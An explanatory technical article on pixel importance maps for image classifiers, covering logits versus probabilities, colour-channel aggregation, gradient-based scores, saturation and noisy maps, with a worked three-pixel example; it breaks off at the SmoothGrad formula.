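# Scoring how much each pixel matters to an image classifier's prediction

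## The classifier, the image and the score to be defined

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are adjusted by training on labelled photographs. The network outputs a probability for each category, without an explanation. An importance map is meant to explain part of that output. It gives each pixel in one photograph an importance score, which is a number for how much that pixel supports one category. Software displays the scores as an image, usually with high-scoring areas in bright colours or red. Developers use these maps to check, for instance, whether a classifier depends on the animal in a picture or on the snow behind it.

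Papers also call an importance map a saliency map, attribution map, sensitivity map or heatmap. "Saliency" has another meaning in the study of vision, where a saliency map marks the places people look first, and researchers can check it against eye-tracking recordings. Those recordings can't confirm an importance map, because it describes a classifier, and it can be correct even when it is bright where no person would look.

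### From pixels to probabilities

The classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. An image *x* of height *H* and width *W* therefore consists of *H* × *W* × 3 numbers. *Saliency Maps* (Sankaran, 2026) uses a worked example with an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 numbers.

Many networks start with convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in 3 colours, for example, has 27 weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to one anywhere in the image. The sums form a new grid, called the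 filter's feature map. A function called ReLU replaces negative sums with 0, and the next convolutional layer takes the resulting maps as its input. The network usually shrinks the maps between layers, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block, so later maps represent more complex patterns but locate them less precisely. Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches instead, have become the leading approach for many image tasks, though *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) notes that convolutional networks often do better when there are few training images.

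Either kind of network ends with one raw score per class, the logit. Write S_k(x) for the logit of class *k*. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum:

p_k(x) = exp(S_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(S_j(x))

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add to 1, and p_k(x) is the class probability. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change any probability. The weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, stay fixed throughout, and only the image varies.

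An importance function E takes the classifier *f*, the image *x* and a class *k*, and returns one number per pixel, so E(f, x, k) is a grid of *H* × *W* scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, posed the task in much this form, ranking pixels by their influence on a class score. The class need not be the most probable one. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, show a photograph of a scuba diver at a coral reef in which the diver and the reef have opposite effects on the "scuba diver" and "coral reef" classes, so each class needs its own map.

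A pixel's importance depends on the classifier as well as the class. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) describes an image made of two identical copies side by side. One classifier might use only the left half and another only the right, with equal accuracy, so their importance maps should differ completely. The paper aims to produce a map that does not depend on a single classifier, which is a different goal from explaining a particular classifier.

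### A classifier with three pixels

Most of the difficulties already appear in an image of three grey pixels, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with a single brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let the classifier have two classes. The other class always has logit 0, and the class to be explained has the logit

S = 6 · min(1, a + b) + 2c − 4

With two classes and one logit at 0, softmax reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−S)). The table gives p for every subset of pixels left on, with the other pixels black.

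| Pixels at brightness 1 | Logit | Class probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0.018 |
| *c* | −2 | 0.119 |
| *a* | 2 | 0.881 |
| *b* | 2 | 0.881 |
| *a*, *b* | 2 | 0.881 |
| *a*, *c* | 4 | 0.982 |
| *b*, *c* | 4 | 0.982 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 4 | 0.982 |

The image to be explained is in the last row, with all three pixels on. Pixels *a* and *b* carry the same evidence, so either can substitute for the other. Pixel *c* carries separate, weaker evidence, which adds 2 to the logit whether or not the other two are on.

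### Why the setup does not fix the score

Many functions take a classifier, an image and a class and return one number per pixel. One returns each pixel's brightness and ignores the classifier. Another traces the outlines of objects, which can make a convincing picture. Sankaran excludes such functions by requiring that the importance map reflect the trained model and not just the structure of the image. Papers call this property faithfulness, meaning the degree to which the map reflects what the classifier computes rather than what looks right to a person. This requirement rules out some bad candidates, but many others remain.

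Training data do not settle the choice either, because each photograph is labelled with its correct class but not with correct scores for its pixels. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a bowl of ramen, which a network labelled "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. One method highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on eggs and chopsticks together, or on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients, but there are no correct scores to check either result against.

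A classifier accepts only complete images, so comparing its output with and without a pixel requires choosing a baseline (a reference image that stands for absence of information) or a fill (the values that replace the removed pixels). Yi and colleagues point out that a grey pixel in an ordinary photograph means the colour grey, not "no information". Black has the same problem, since in a photograph of a black cat the black pixels are the evidence. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, calls the common practice of covering part of the image with a grey square an arbitrary choice and says that a blur or another shape would do as well.

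Even if everyone agrees to turn pixels off by making them black, the overlap between *a* and *b* leaves their scores open. Turning off either one alone changes nothing, but turning off both lowers the logit by 6. No two scores can reproduce all three effects by addition, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 6. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that one number per input gives too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions between inputs. They proved that the five methods they compared predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs only where the model behaves linearly. Any score for a real network therefore omits some information about these effects, and the candidate scores differ in what they omit.

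People can also disagree about whether importance concerns the classifier or the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with two inputs. The first is the target minus some nuisance, and the second is the nuisance itself, which is statistically unrelated to the target. The best linear model adds the two to recover the target exactly, so it gives the nuisance a weight of 1, though the nuisance alone is useless for prediction. In photographs, the nuisance could be lighting or weather. The nuisance should get a substantial score if scores describe the model's computation, but 0 if they describe which inputs are associated with the class. Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of importance scores, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, require the second kind of score, which the popular methods do not provide.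 Faithfulness as defined above concerns the first kind.

Most of the research has proceeded without a definition. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. These shares are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of 25 spot checks, but the gap is wide. Haufe and colleagues call this circular, because the method defines the problem it solves. In a fairly harmless example, Bertoin and colleagues define a map as whatever quantifies each feature's contribution to the class probability, and then assume that some adequate method provides it. That is enough for their purpose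 of improving training, but it would not help anyone choose a method.

### Sensitivity, contribution and regions

Some of the disagreement disappears once the question is more specific than "how important is this pixel?". A score can measure the pixel's sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly, or its contribution, which is how much of the output is due to the pixel. It can also indicate whether the pixel belongs to a region that is sufficient for the class or one that is necessary for it.

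Sensitivity is based on the derivative of the logit with respect to a pixel's brightness. This is the value that the change in the logit divided by the change in brightness approaches as the change in brightness shrinks to zero. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the logit, and a negative one means that it lowers it. Estimating the derivatives by changing one value at a time would take an extra run of the network for each of the 150,528 numbers. Backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass. It starts at the logit and works back layer by layer, multiplying the slopes of the steps along each path and adding the products for all paths that lead to the same pixel. Training uses the same procedure to find derivatives with respect to the weights, and then changes the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the backward pass continues to the image.

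In the three-pixel classifier, the logit equals 2 − 6h + 2c, where h = max(0, 1 − a − b) is a single ReLU unit. With all pixels at 1, the quantity inside the ReLU is −1, so h is 0 and stays at 0 under any small change. The path from *a* to the logit has slopes −1, 0 and −6, so the sensitivity to *a* is their product, 0. The sensitivity to *b* is also 0, and the sensitivity to *c* is 2. In a darker image with *a* and *b* both at 0.2, the ReLU has slope 1 and the same path gives (−1) × 1 × (−6) = 6. Sensitivity therefore depends heavily on the image at which it is measured, and for the fully lit image it ranks *c* above the two pixels that provide most of the evidence.

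Sensitivity correctly describes how small changes to the pixels affect the score. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show its limits with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and probably raise the score for "rooster", so those pixels can have high sensitivity even though yellow flowers are no sign of a rooster. Samek and colleagues conclude that sensitivity explains a variation of the output but not its value.

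A pixel's contribution is its share of the difference between the classifier's output on the image and its output on a baseline. Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how contributions differ from derivatives. Final capital is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so someone with a spare dollar should put it in the second. But if the original investments were $100,000 and $1,000, the first produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Contributions therefore rank the two investments in the opposite order from derivatives, and both rankings are correct.

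For the three pixels, with black as the baseline, the logit rises from −4 to 4, so there are 8 units to divide among them. Pixel *c* accounts for 2 units in every row of the table. The other 6 come from *a* and *b*, and the table does not determine how to divide them. An even split treats interchangeable pixels alike, which is an attractive principle, but we would have to add it as an assumption. The derivatives do not settle the split either, because they are 0 for both pixels. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) object to the plain derivative because it can be 0 for an input that matters, and they illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat.

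A region, or group of pixels, is sufficient if the class probability stays high when a fill replaces everything outside it. A region is necessary if replacing it makes the class probability fall. The whole photograph normally meets both conditions, so the definitions are informative only if the region must also be small. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, therefore look for the smallest region of each kind. In their photograph of a seal, some parts of the face with whiskers were enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident, though a person would struggle to recognise what was left. The region they had to remove to destroy the prediction was much larger. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) includes the replacement values in both definitions, which makes it clear that the answer may depend on the fill.

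*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a photograph with two dogs. Either dog is enough to keep the class "dog", so both must change before the class is lost. Pixels *a* and *b* behave in the same way. If "high" means a probability above 0.5, the smallest sufficient region is *a* alone or *b* alone, and the smallest necessary region is the two together. Pixel *c*, the only one with any sensitivity, is in none of these regions. The regions depend on the cutoff as well as on the fill. At a cutoff of 0.9, the smallest sufficient regions are *a* with *c* and *b* with *c*, and the smallest necessary region is *c* alone, because removing it lowers the probability to 0.881.

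### Rankings, selected regions and signed shares

The form of the answer also matters. A ranking gives only the order of the pixels, so squaring a set of positive scores leaves it unchanged. Experiments that delete pixels in order of importance use only the ranking. A selected region either includes or excludes each pixel. A softer version is a mask, which is a map of values from 0 to 1 for how much of each pixel is kept.

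Signed shares carry the most information. They are measured here in logits, and they add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs on the image and on the baseline. A negative share marks evidence against the class. However, scores can have signs without being shares. Yi and colleagues show a parachute that a network classified as a balloon, and their map marks the orange fabric as evidence for "balloon" and the rope as evidence against it. Their scores compare the prediction with and without each patch, so they need not add up to a fixed total.

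Sorting the shares ranks the pixels, and keeping the top-ranked pixels gives a region, but it may not be the region one wanted. In the three-pixel example, if the 8 units are split as 3 for *a*, 3 for *b* and 2 for *c*, the two highest-ranked pixels are *a* and *b*. Together they give a probability of 0.881, whereas *a* and *c* would give 0.982.

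## Which output to explain, and how three colour channels become one score

An importance map could explain either the three-pixel classifier's logit or its class probability, and the choice can change which pixel matters more. In a photograph, each pixel has three colour values and many methods return a separate number for each, so we must also choose how to combine those numbers into one score.

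### Four outputs

Besides the logit S_c and the class probability p_c, the output to explain can be the log-probability or the log-odds. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of p_c, which is 0 when the classifier is certain of the class and becomes more negative as the class becomes less likely. Training usually adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the correct class. The log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), compares the probability of the class with the combined probability of all the others. In terms of logits, it equals S_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(S_k).

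In the three-pixel classifier, the only other class has logit 0, so the log-odds equals the logit. The table shows how much each output rises when a black pixel turns white.

| Output | *a* turns white, others black | *c* turns white, others black | *c* turns white, *a* and *b* already white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit or log-odds | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Class probability | 0.863 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Log-probability | 3.891 | 1.891 | 0.109 |

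When the starting image is black, pixel *a* changes the logit 3 times as much as *c* does, the probability about 8.5 times as much and the log-probability about twice as much. The effect of *c* on the log-probability also depends heavily on whether the other evidence is already present, whereas its effect on the log-odds is always 2. This constant effect makes log-odds convenient for dividing an output into shares. It also agrees with Bayes' rule, under which independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds.

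### The derivative of a probability

For scores that measure sensitivity, we need the derivative of each output. Write S′_j for the derivative of the logit of class *j* with respect to one pixel value. The log-probability is S_c − log Σ_j exp(S_j). Differentiating the second term gives each exp(S_j) times S′_j, divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is the mean of the logit derivatives weighted by the class probabilities. So the derivative of the log-probability is S′_c − Σ_j p_j S′_j. The derivative of a logarithm is also p′_c / p_c, and multiplying by p_c gives

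p′_c = p_c · (S′_c − Σ_j p_j S′_j)

A pixel therefore affects the probability only if it affects the logit of the class differently from the weighted average of all the logits.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and we want to explain the first. One pixel has logit derivatives (3, 3, 3). Their mean, weighted by the class probabilities, is 3, so the derivative of the first class's probability is 0.7 × (3 − 3) = 0. Another pixel has logit derivatives (1, −2, 0). Their weighted mean is 0.7 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.3, so the derivative of the probability is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49. The first pixel therefore scores higher than the second if we explain the logit (3 versus 1), but lower if we explain the probability (0 versus 0.49). Brightening the first pixel raises all three logits equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between the classes.

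Log-probability and log-odds both increase with the probability. Their derivatives are p′_c divided by p_c and by p_c(1 − p_c) respectively, and each divisor is the same for every pixel in the image. All three outputs therefore rank the pixels of one image identically, and their maps look the same once software has rescaled them for display. So for a map computed from derivatives at a single image, the choice is between the logit and any of these three. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, tried the log-probability in Grad-CAM, a method that uses derivatives at a late convolutional layer, and could barely see a difference from the probability. They did see a difference in a variant that adds up derivatives over a series of images between a baseline and the photograph, because the divisor changes from one image to the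 next and rescaling the final map can't remove it.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that any function g(x) of the image, not just a constant, can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities for any image. Every exponential in the softmax gains the same factor, exp(g(x)), which cancels. But the derivative of each logit changes by the derivative of *g*, which can be anything.

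In the running example, adding 5*b* to both logits leaves every probability in the original table unchanged. But it raises the logit derivative for *b* from 0 to 5, above the 2 for *c*. The derivative for *a* stays at 0, even though *a* and *b* still have interchangeable effects on the probabilities. Adding −2*c* to both logits instead would make all three derivatives 0. Contributions change too. With 5*b* added, the logit rises from −4 for the black image to 9 for the fully lit one, so there are 13 units to divide among the pixels instead of 8, although the log-odds still rises by 8.

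In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this to VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They added to every logit 10 times the sum of the values at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, the last layer that shrinks the feature maps. The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original. Grad-CAM applied to the altered network's logits highlighted the top-left corner of the photograph for both "soccer ball" and "maze", whereas the original network's map for "maze" had highlighted the lines on the grass. The maps for probabilities did not change.

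Lerma and Lucas show only a few photographs, but their result follows from the algebra and doesn't need a large sample. They warn that someone could plant such a change in a publicly shared network, where users would have trouble noticing it. Further training would not remove the change, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

The demonstration does not show whether ordinary networks have a large common term in their logits. The usual training loss does not prevent one. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class *k* is p_k − t_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class *k*, and t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to 0 over the classes, so the loss does not push the logits up or down together.

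Maps made from logit derivatives often look sensible, which is puzzling if those derivatives can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation that treats exp(S_k(x)), up to a constant, as a probability density, a measure of how common the image *x* is among images of class *k*. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives the softmax exactly. Under this interpretation, the logit derivative describes how changing a pixel makes the image more or less typical of the class, but not necessarily how the classifier chooses between classes. The maps would look sensible if the network's implied density resembled that of real photographs.

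To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra training term that pulled its implied density towards that of the real images, and another had a term that worked against this. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with maps from the first network, more with maps from an ordinary network, and most with maps from the second. The first network's maps were also better than the ordinary network's own maps at explaining the ordinary network.

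That last result makes it harder to treat a logit map as a description of one particular classifier. It fits the idea that these maps partly reflect what photographs of a class look like. However, the evidence comes from small images and one type of network, and the extra training term lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend measuring the effect of deleting pixels by the change in probability or accuracy rather than by the change in the logit alone. The altered three-pixel classifier shows why. With 5*b* added to both logits, blackening *b* in the fully lit image lowers the class logit from 9 to 4 but leaves the probability at 0.982.

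### The case for logits

Even so, logits are the usual choice. Simonyan and colleagues used them, and so does the original Grad-CAM, though Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use probabilities. One practical reason is that the derivative of a probability shrinks as the classifier approaches certainty. With two classes and the other logit fixed, it equals p(1 − p) times the logit derivative. In the fully lit three-pixel image this factor is 0.018, so the derivative with respect to *c* is 0.035 for the probability, compared with 2 for the logit. If *a* and *b* dim to 0.2, the probability drops to 0.599 and its derivative rises to 0.48, almost 14 times as high, although the logit derivative is still 2.

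The factor is the same for every pixel in an image, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it does matter when comparing images. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that detect damaged barley grains. They warn that scaling each map to its own maximum makes weak and strong scores look alike, and instead divide all the maps in a set by one common value. On such a scale, maps made from probability derivatives would look faint for the images the classifier is most certain about.

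Rounding causes a worse problem. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows a photograph that a network classified as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the logit but not when applied to the probability. Neural networks usually compute with about seven significant digits, too few to distinguish such a probability from 1, so rounding probably made the derivatives useless. The log-probability has a similar weakness, since its derivative also approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1. Srinivas and Fleuret note that small irregularities left over from training can then outweigh what remains of the derivative.

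Simonyan and colleagues used logits for a different reason. They were generating images that the network would assign strongly to a class, and they observed that lowering the logits of other classes is enough to raise a class's probability. They also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were less clear. Their reason also applies to importance maps, although they gave it only for generated images. In the three-class example, the pixel with logit derivatives (1, −2, 0) has a probability derivative of 0.49, of which 0.21 comes from raising the first class's logit and 0.28 from lowering the second's. A pixel with derivatives (0, −3.5, 0) would also score 0.49 without affecting the first logit.

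Whether that counts against probabilities depends on what you want to explain. A pixel that rules out the main alternative does help explain why the classifier chose this class over the others. Separating evidence for a class from evidence against its rivals also requires each logit to mean something by itself, and the shift argument undermines that. Adding 3.5 times the pixel's brightness to every logit changes the derivatives from (0, −3.5, 0) to (3.5, 0, 3.5). The probabilities stay the same, but evidence against the second class now looks like evidence for the first and third.

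Cai proves a related result for Grad-CAM. Let E_k be the map for the logit of class *k*, before the final step that removes negative values. The map for the probability of class *c* is then

p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k (E_c − E_k)

Explaining the probability instead of the logit subtracts the other classes' maps from the target class's map, with the most likely of those classes weighted most heavily. The softmax derivative has the same form, with single derivatives in place of whole maps. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for the logit of "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the map for the probability did not.

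Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability to combine the advantages of both. The logit keeps the map from vanishing when the classifier is nearly certain, and the log-probability subtracts the rival classes' maps. But the sum still includes the logit itself, so the shift argument still applies. In the running example, adding 5*b* to both logits would raise the score of *b* from 0 to 5, as before.

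Log-odds avoids both problems. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the log-odds unchanged. The corresponding Grad-CAM map is Σ_{k≠c} (E_c − E_k) · p_k / (1 − p_c), which does not fade near certainty because its weights always add up to 1. A program has to compute the log-odds directly from the logits, because a probability that has rounded to 1 would give an infinite value. Log-odds therefore looks like the best default for explaining why a classifier favours one class over the rest, although the argument for it is mathematical rather than experimental.

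Lerma and Lucas instead recommend probabilities in general, with logits as a possible exception for methods that suffer from vanishing derivatives. Derivatives are not fully reliable for any of these outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple, such as 0.001 · sin(10,000*x*) for a pixel value *x*, changes the log-probability by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 10. Unlike the common shift, the ripple changes the classifier's output. The derivative correctly describes that change at a very small scale, but few people want an explanation at that scale.

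### Combining red, green and blue

The examples so far have one brightness value per pixel. In a colour photograph, backpropagation gives three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel. The table shows four common ways of combining them into one score, applied to three pixels. Each pixel's derivatives are listed in the order red, green, blue.

| Rule | (0.3, −0.5, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
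|---|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Signed sum | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Sum of magnitudes | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Euclidean length | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squares. The grey pixel in the middle column ranks first by signed sum and by sum of magnitudes, second by Euclidean length, and last by largest magnitude.

Each rule measures the effect of a different small change to the pixel. The signed sum is how fast the output rises if all three channels brighten equally. The largest magnitude is how fast the output can change if only one channel is adjusted. The sum of magnitudes is how fast the output rises if every channel changes by the same amount, each in whichever direction raises the output. The Euclidean length is how fast the output can rise if the colour may change in any way, with the size of the change measured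 as a straight-line distance in the space of red, green and blue.

The signed sum is the only one of the four that keeps a sign, but it misses effects that depend on hue. A classifier might detect pink patches on grain partly by subtracting green from red. A pixel's derivatives could then be (1, −1, 0), and its signed sum would be 0 even though its colour matters. The largest magnitude would be 1 both for this pixel and for one with derivatives (1, 1, 1), because it ignores the other two values. The sum of magnitudes and the Euclidean length use all three values but do not show whether their signs agree.

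A pixel's contribution to an output difference is the signed sum of the contributions of its three colour values. If they are combined in any other way, the pixel contributions generally no longer add up to the difference. Taking the mean, for example, keeps the ranking and the sign but divides the total by 3.

Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the largest magnitude of its three colour channels. According to its documentation, Xplique, a software library of explanation methods, does the same by default to match their paper. The library can also use the minimum, mean or sum, but these don't restore the sign because it takes absolute values first. The documentation also recommends explaining the layer before the softmax.

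Few studies compare rules for combining the channels. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no agreed rule in the literature and tried ten. Their network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, such as what a large ball is made of. For questions about one object, they assumed that the highest scores should fall on that object, and they tested this with mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies on the object. If the object covers 500 pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the 500 highest-scoring pixels that lie on it.

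The largest magnitude gave the best rank accuracy for every method that needed such a rule. The squared Euclidean length gave the best mass accuracy, in some cases after dropping negative values. The mass accuracy result is partly due to squaring, which increases the share of the total held by high scores. If one pixel on the object scores 3 and one pixel off it scores 1, the object has 75% of the total. Squaring the scores gives 9 and 1, which raises the object's share to 90% without adding information about the classifier. Squaring cannot change a ranking of positive scores, so the rank result is better evidence about the rules themselves, though it still concerns only how well the scores locate an object. Arras and colleagues needed positive maps for both measures, so their test cannot show whether a sign would have been useful.

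### What the sign means

A pixel can support the class and still have a negative derivative. In the earlier example of a black cat, the fur supports the class, but brightening it may well lower the logit for "cat", so its derivatives would be negative. Discarding the sign of a sensitivity score loses the direction of the change, which is acceptable for many purposes. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, wanted to find the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and the magnitude is enough for that.

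Discarding the sign is more harmful for contributions, because a negative contribution is evidence against the class. If one region adds 3 to the log-odds and another subtracts 3, a map of magnitudes shows both equally bright. Someone checking the classifier could then mistake the strongest evidence against a prediction for evidence in its favour. Tětková and colleagues give a similar warning about using the largest magnitude or the Euclidean length. Rules that keep the sign can also disagree. For channel values of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, the mean is about −0.03, but the largest signed value, which Tětková and colleagues also tried, is 0.3.

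With two classes, discarding the sign can make it impossible to tell which class a map explains. The two probabilities add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. In the fully lit three-pixel image, the derivative of the probability with respect to *c* is 0.035 for the class we are explaining and −0.035 for the other class. The magnitudes are equal at every pixel, so the two maps are identical. The same is true for log-odds. With more than two classes, the maps may differ, but the maps for two classes will be similar whenever those two share nearly all the probability.

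Setting negative scores to 0 is a common compromise that keeps the evidence for the class and hides the evidence against it. The result depends on whether the program does this before or after adding the channels. If a pixel's three channels contribute 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, removing the negative value before adding gives 0.4, so the pixel appears to support the class. Adding first gives −0.1, which then becomes 0. Cai discusses the same choice for the feature maps in Grad-CAM and argues for removing negative values only after adding, because the sign of a location's total contribution is what matters.

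## Scores based on the derivative

Before deep networks became the standard for image classification, methods for finding important inputs usually gave one set of results for a whole dataset. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) instead scored the inputs separately for each case, using the derivative of the class probability with respect to each input, evaluated at that case.

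One classifier distinguished handwritten 2s from 8s in images of 16 by 16 pixels. Because it produced only labels, the derivatives were calculated from a smooth approximation of it, which disagreed with the original on 2% of the test images. For a 2, the derivatives highlighted the missing strokes that would make it an 8. Changing the images step by step in the direction of the derivatives turned some 2s into 8s, but other digits never changed class.

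They also tried the method on a classifier that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average derivative, nine of the ten that chemists already knew to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138. For steroids, the derivative for one of the harmful substructures was close to 0, which is correct because steroids are immune to it. So derivatives can recover real knowledge, at least when people might want to make small changes to the inputs. Chemists add and remove substructures, but few people want to know how making one pixel slightly brighter would affect a prediction.

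### A linear approximation to a deep network

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network in 2013, using the logit instead of the probability. They started from a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each weight is the change in the logit per unit of brightness, whatever the other pixels are doing, so its magnitude is a natural importance score. A deep network has no such fixed weight for each pixel. But close to a particular photograph x⁰, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its logit by a linear function:

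S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σ_i w_i (x_i − x⁰_i), with w_i = ∂S/∂x_i at x⁰

A single backward pass computes every derivative w_i. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" kept the derivative with the largest magnitude among each pixel's three colour channels, ignoring its sign, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" then used the maps to find objects. Entrants in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge had to name an object's class and draw a box around it, with five guesses allowed. The paper's method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on labelled locations and the paper's network was trained only on class labels. The same team's entry from the year before had used location labels and had an error of 50.0%. At the time, this was good evidence that a network trained only to name objects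 also learns something about where they are.

It is much weaker evidence that the scores are right. Simonyan and colleagues expected the map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so instead of drawing the box directly from the map, they used the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background's. A segmentation program then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece. A few well-placed high scores can therefore be enough for a good box, even if most of the ranking is wrong.

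The test also assumes that the classifier relies on the object. A correct map will fail if the network recognises sled dogs by the snow, and a program that only traces outlines could pass.

### Saturated evidence

In the fully lit three-pixel image, the sensitivities are 0, 0 and 2, so the Taylor expansion of the logit is 2 + 2*c*. Pixels *a* and *b* don't appear in it, so only *c*, the pixel with the weakest evidence, counts as important. For the black image, the expansion gives a logit of 2, but the true value is −4.

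This is called saturation, and it happens when there is so much evidence of one kind that slightly more or less makes no difference. Switching from the logit to the probability or the log-odds doesn't help, because a pixel that has no effect on any logit has no effect on anything computed from the logits.

Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed the problem. In their example, the members of one class lie between two clusters of another. The probability of the first class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so its derivative there is 0. They suggested using second derivatives at such points, which show the line along which the probability curves most, but not which way to move along it. They conceded that this also fails if the probability is flat over a whole region, as with *a* and *b*, whose second derivatives are also 0.

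### Why the maps look noisy

On real photographs, the most noticeable problem is noise. The high scores are scattered, and neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour can get very different scores. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three explanations from earlier work. The network may really depend on these scattered pixels. The derivative may jump from one image to the next because ReLU units and max-pooling make the logit piecewise linear. Or saturation may give the informative pixels small derivatives, so that they don't stand out.

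Some of the pattern comes from the layers that shrink the feature maps, such as those that move the filter two positions at a time (a stride of 2). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, moving with stride 2 across an image of 16 by 16 pixels. The filter multiplies each pixel by exactly one of these weights, so the derivative of the summed output is −1 at a quarter of the pixels, in a regular grid, and 1 at the rest, whatever the image shows.

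*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a more extreme case in ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used convolutional networks. Some of their filters cover a single position and have stride 2, so these filters skip three quarters of the positions and pass no derivative back to them.

Max-pooling has a similar effect because it passes the whole derivative to the largest value in each block. If a block contains 0.90, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.40, the whole derivative goes to the position with 0.90, and a tiny change to the photograph can move it to the position with 0.89. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured the fine-grained variation in the derivatives at each layer of a ResNet50 and found a jump at the max-pooling operations. The pattern was clearly different in a version with average pooling, which divides the derivative equally within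 a block.

Backpropagation computes these grid patterns correctly, although papers call them artefacts. If a filter skips a pixel, that pixel has no effect through that filter. The grid is therefore a real property of the network, but it doesn't help explain why this photograph got this label. Removing it may well make the map more readable, but the result is no longer an unmodified measure of the network's sensitivity.

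### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, in *SmoothGrad* (2017), started from the observation that derivatives fluctuate sharply under changes to the image too small for a person to see. Their remedy was to add random noise to the photograph many times and average the maps:

E(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∂S/∂x at (x + ε_i)

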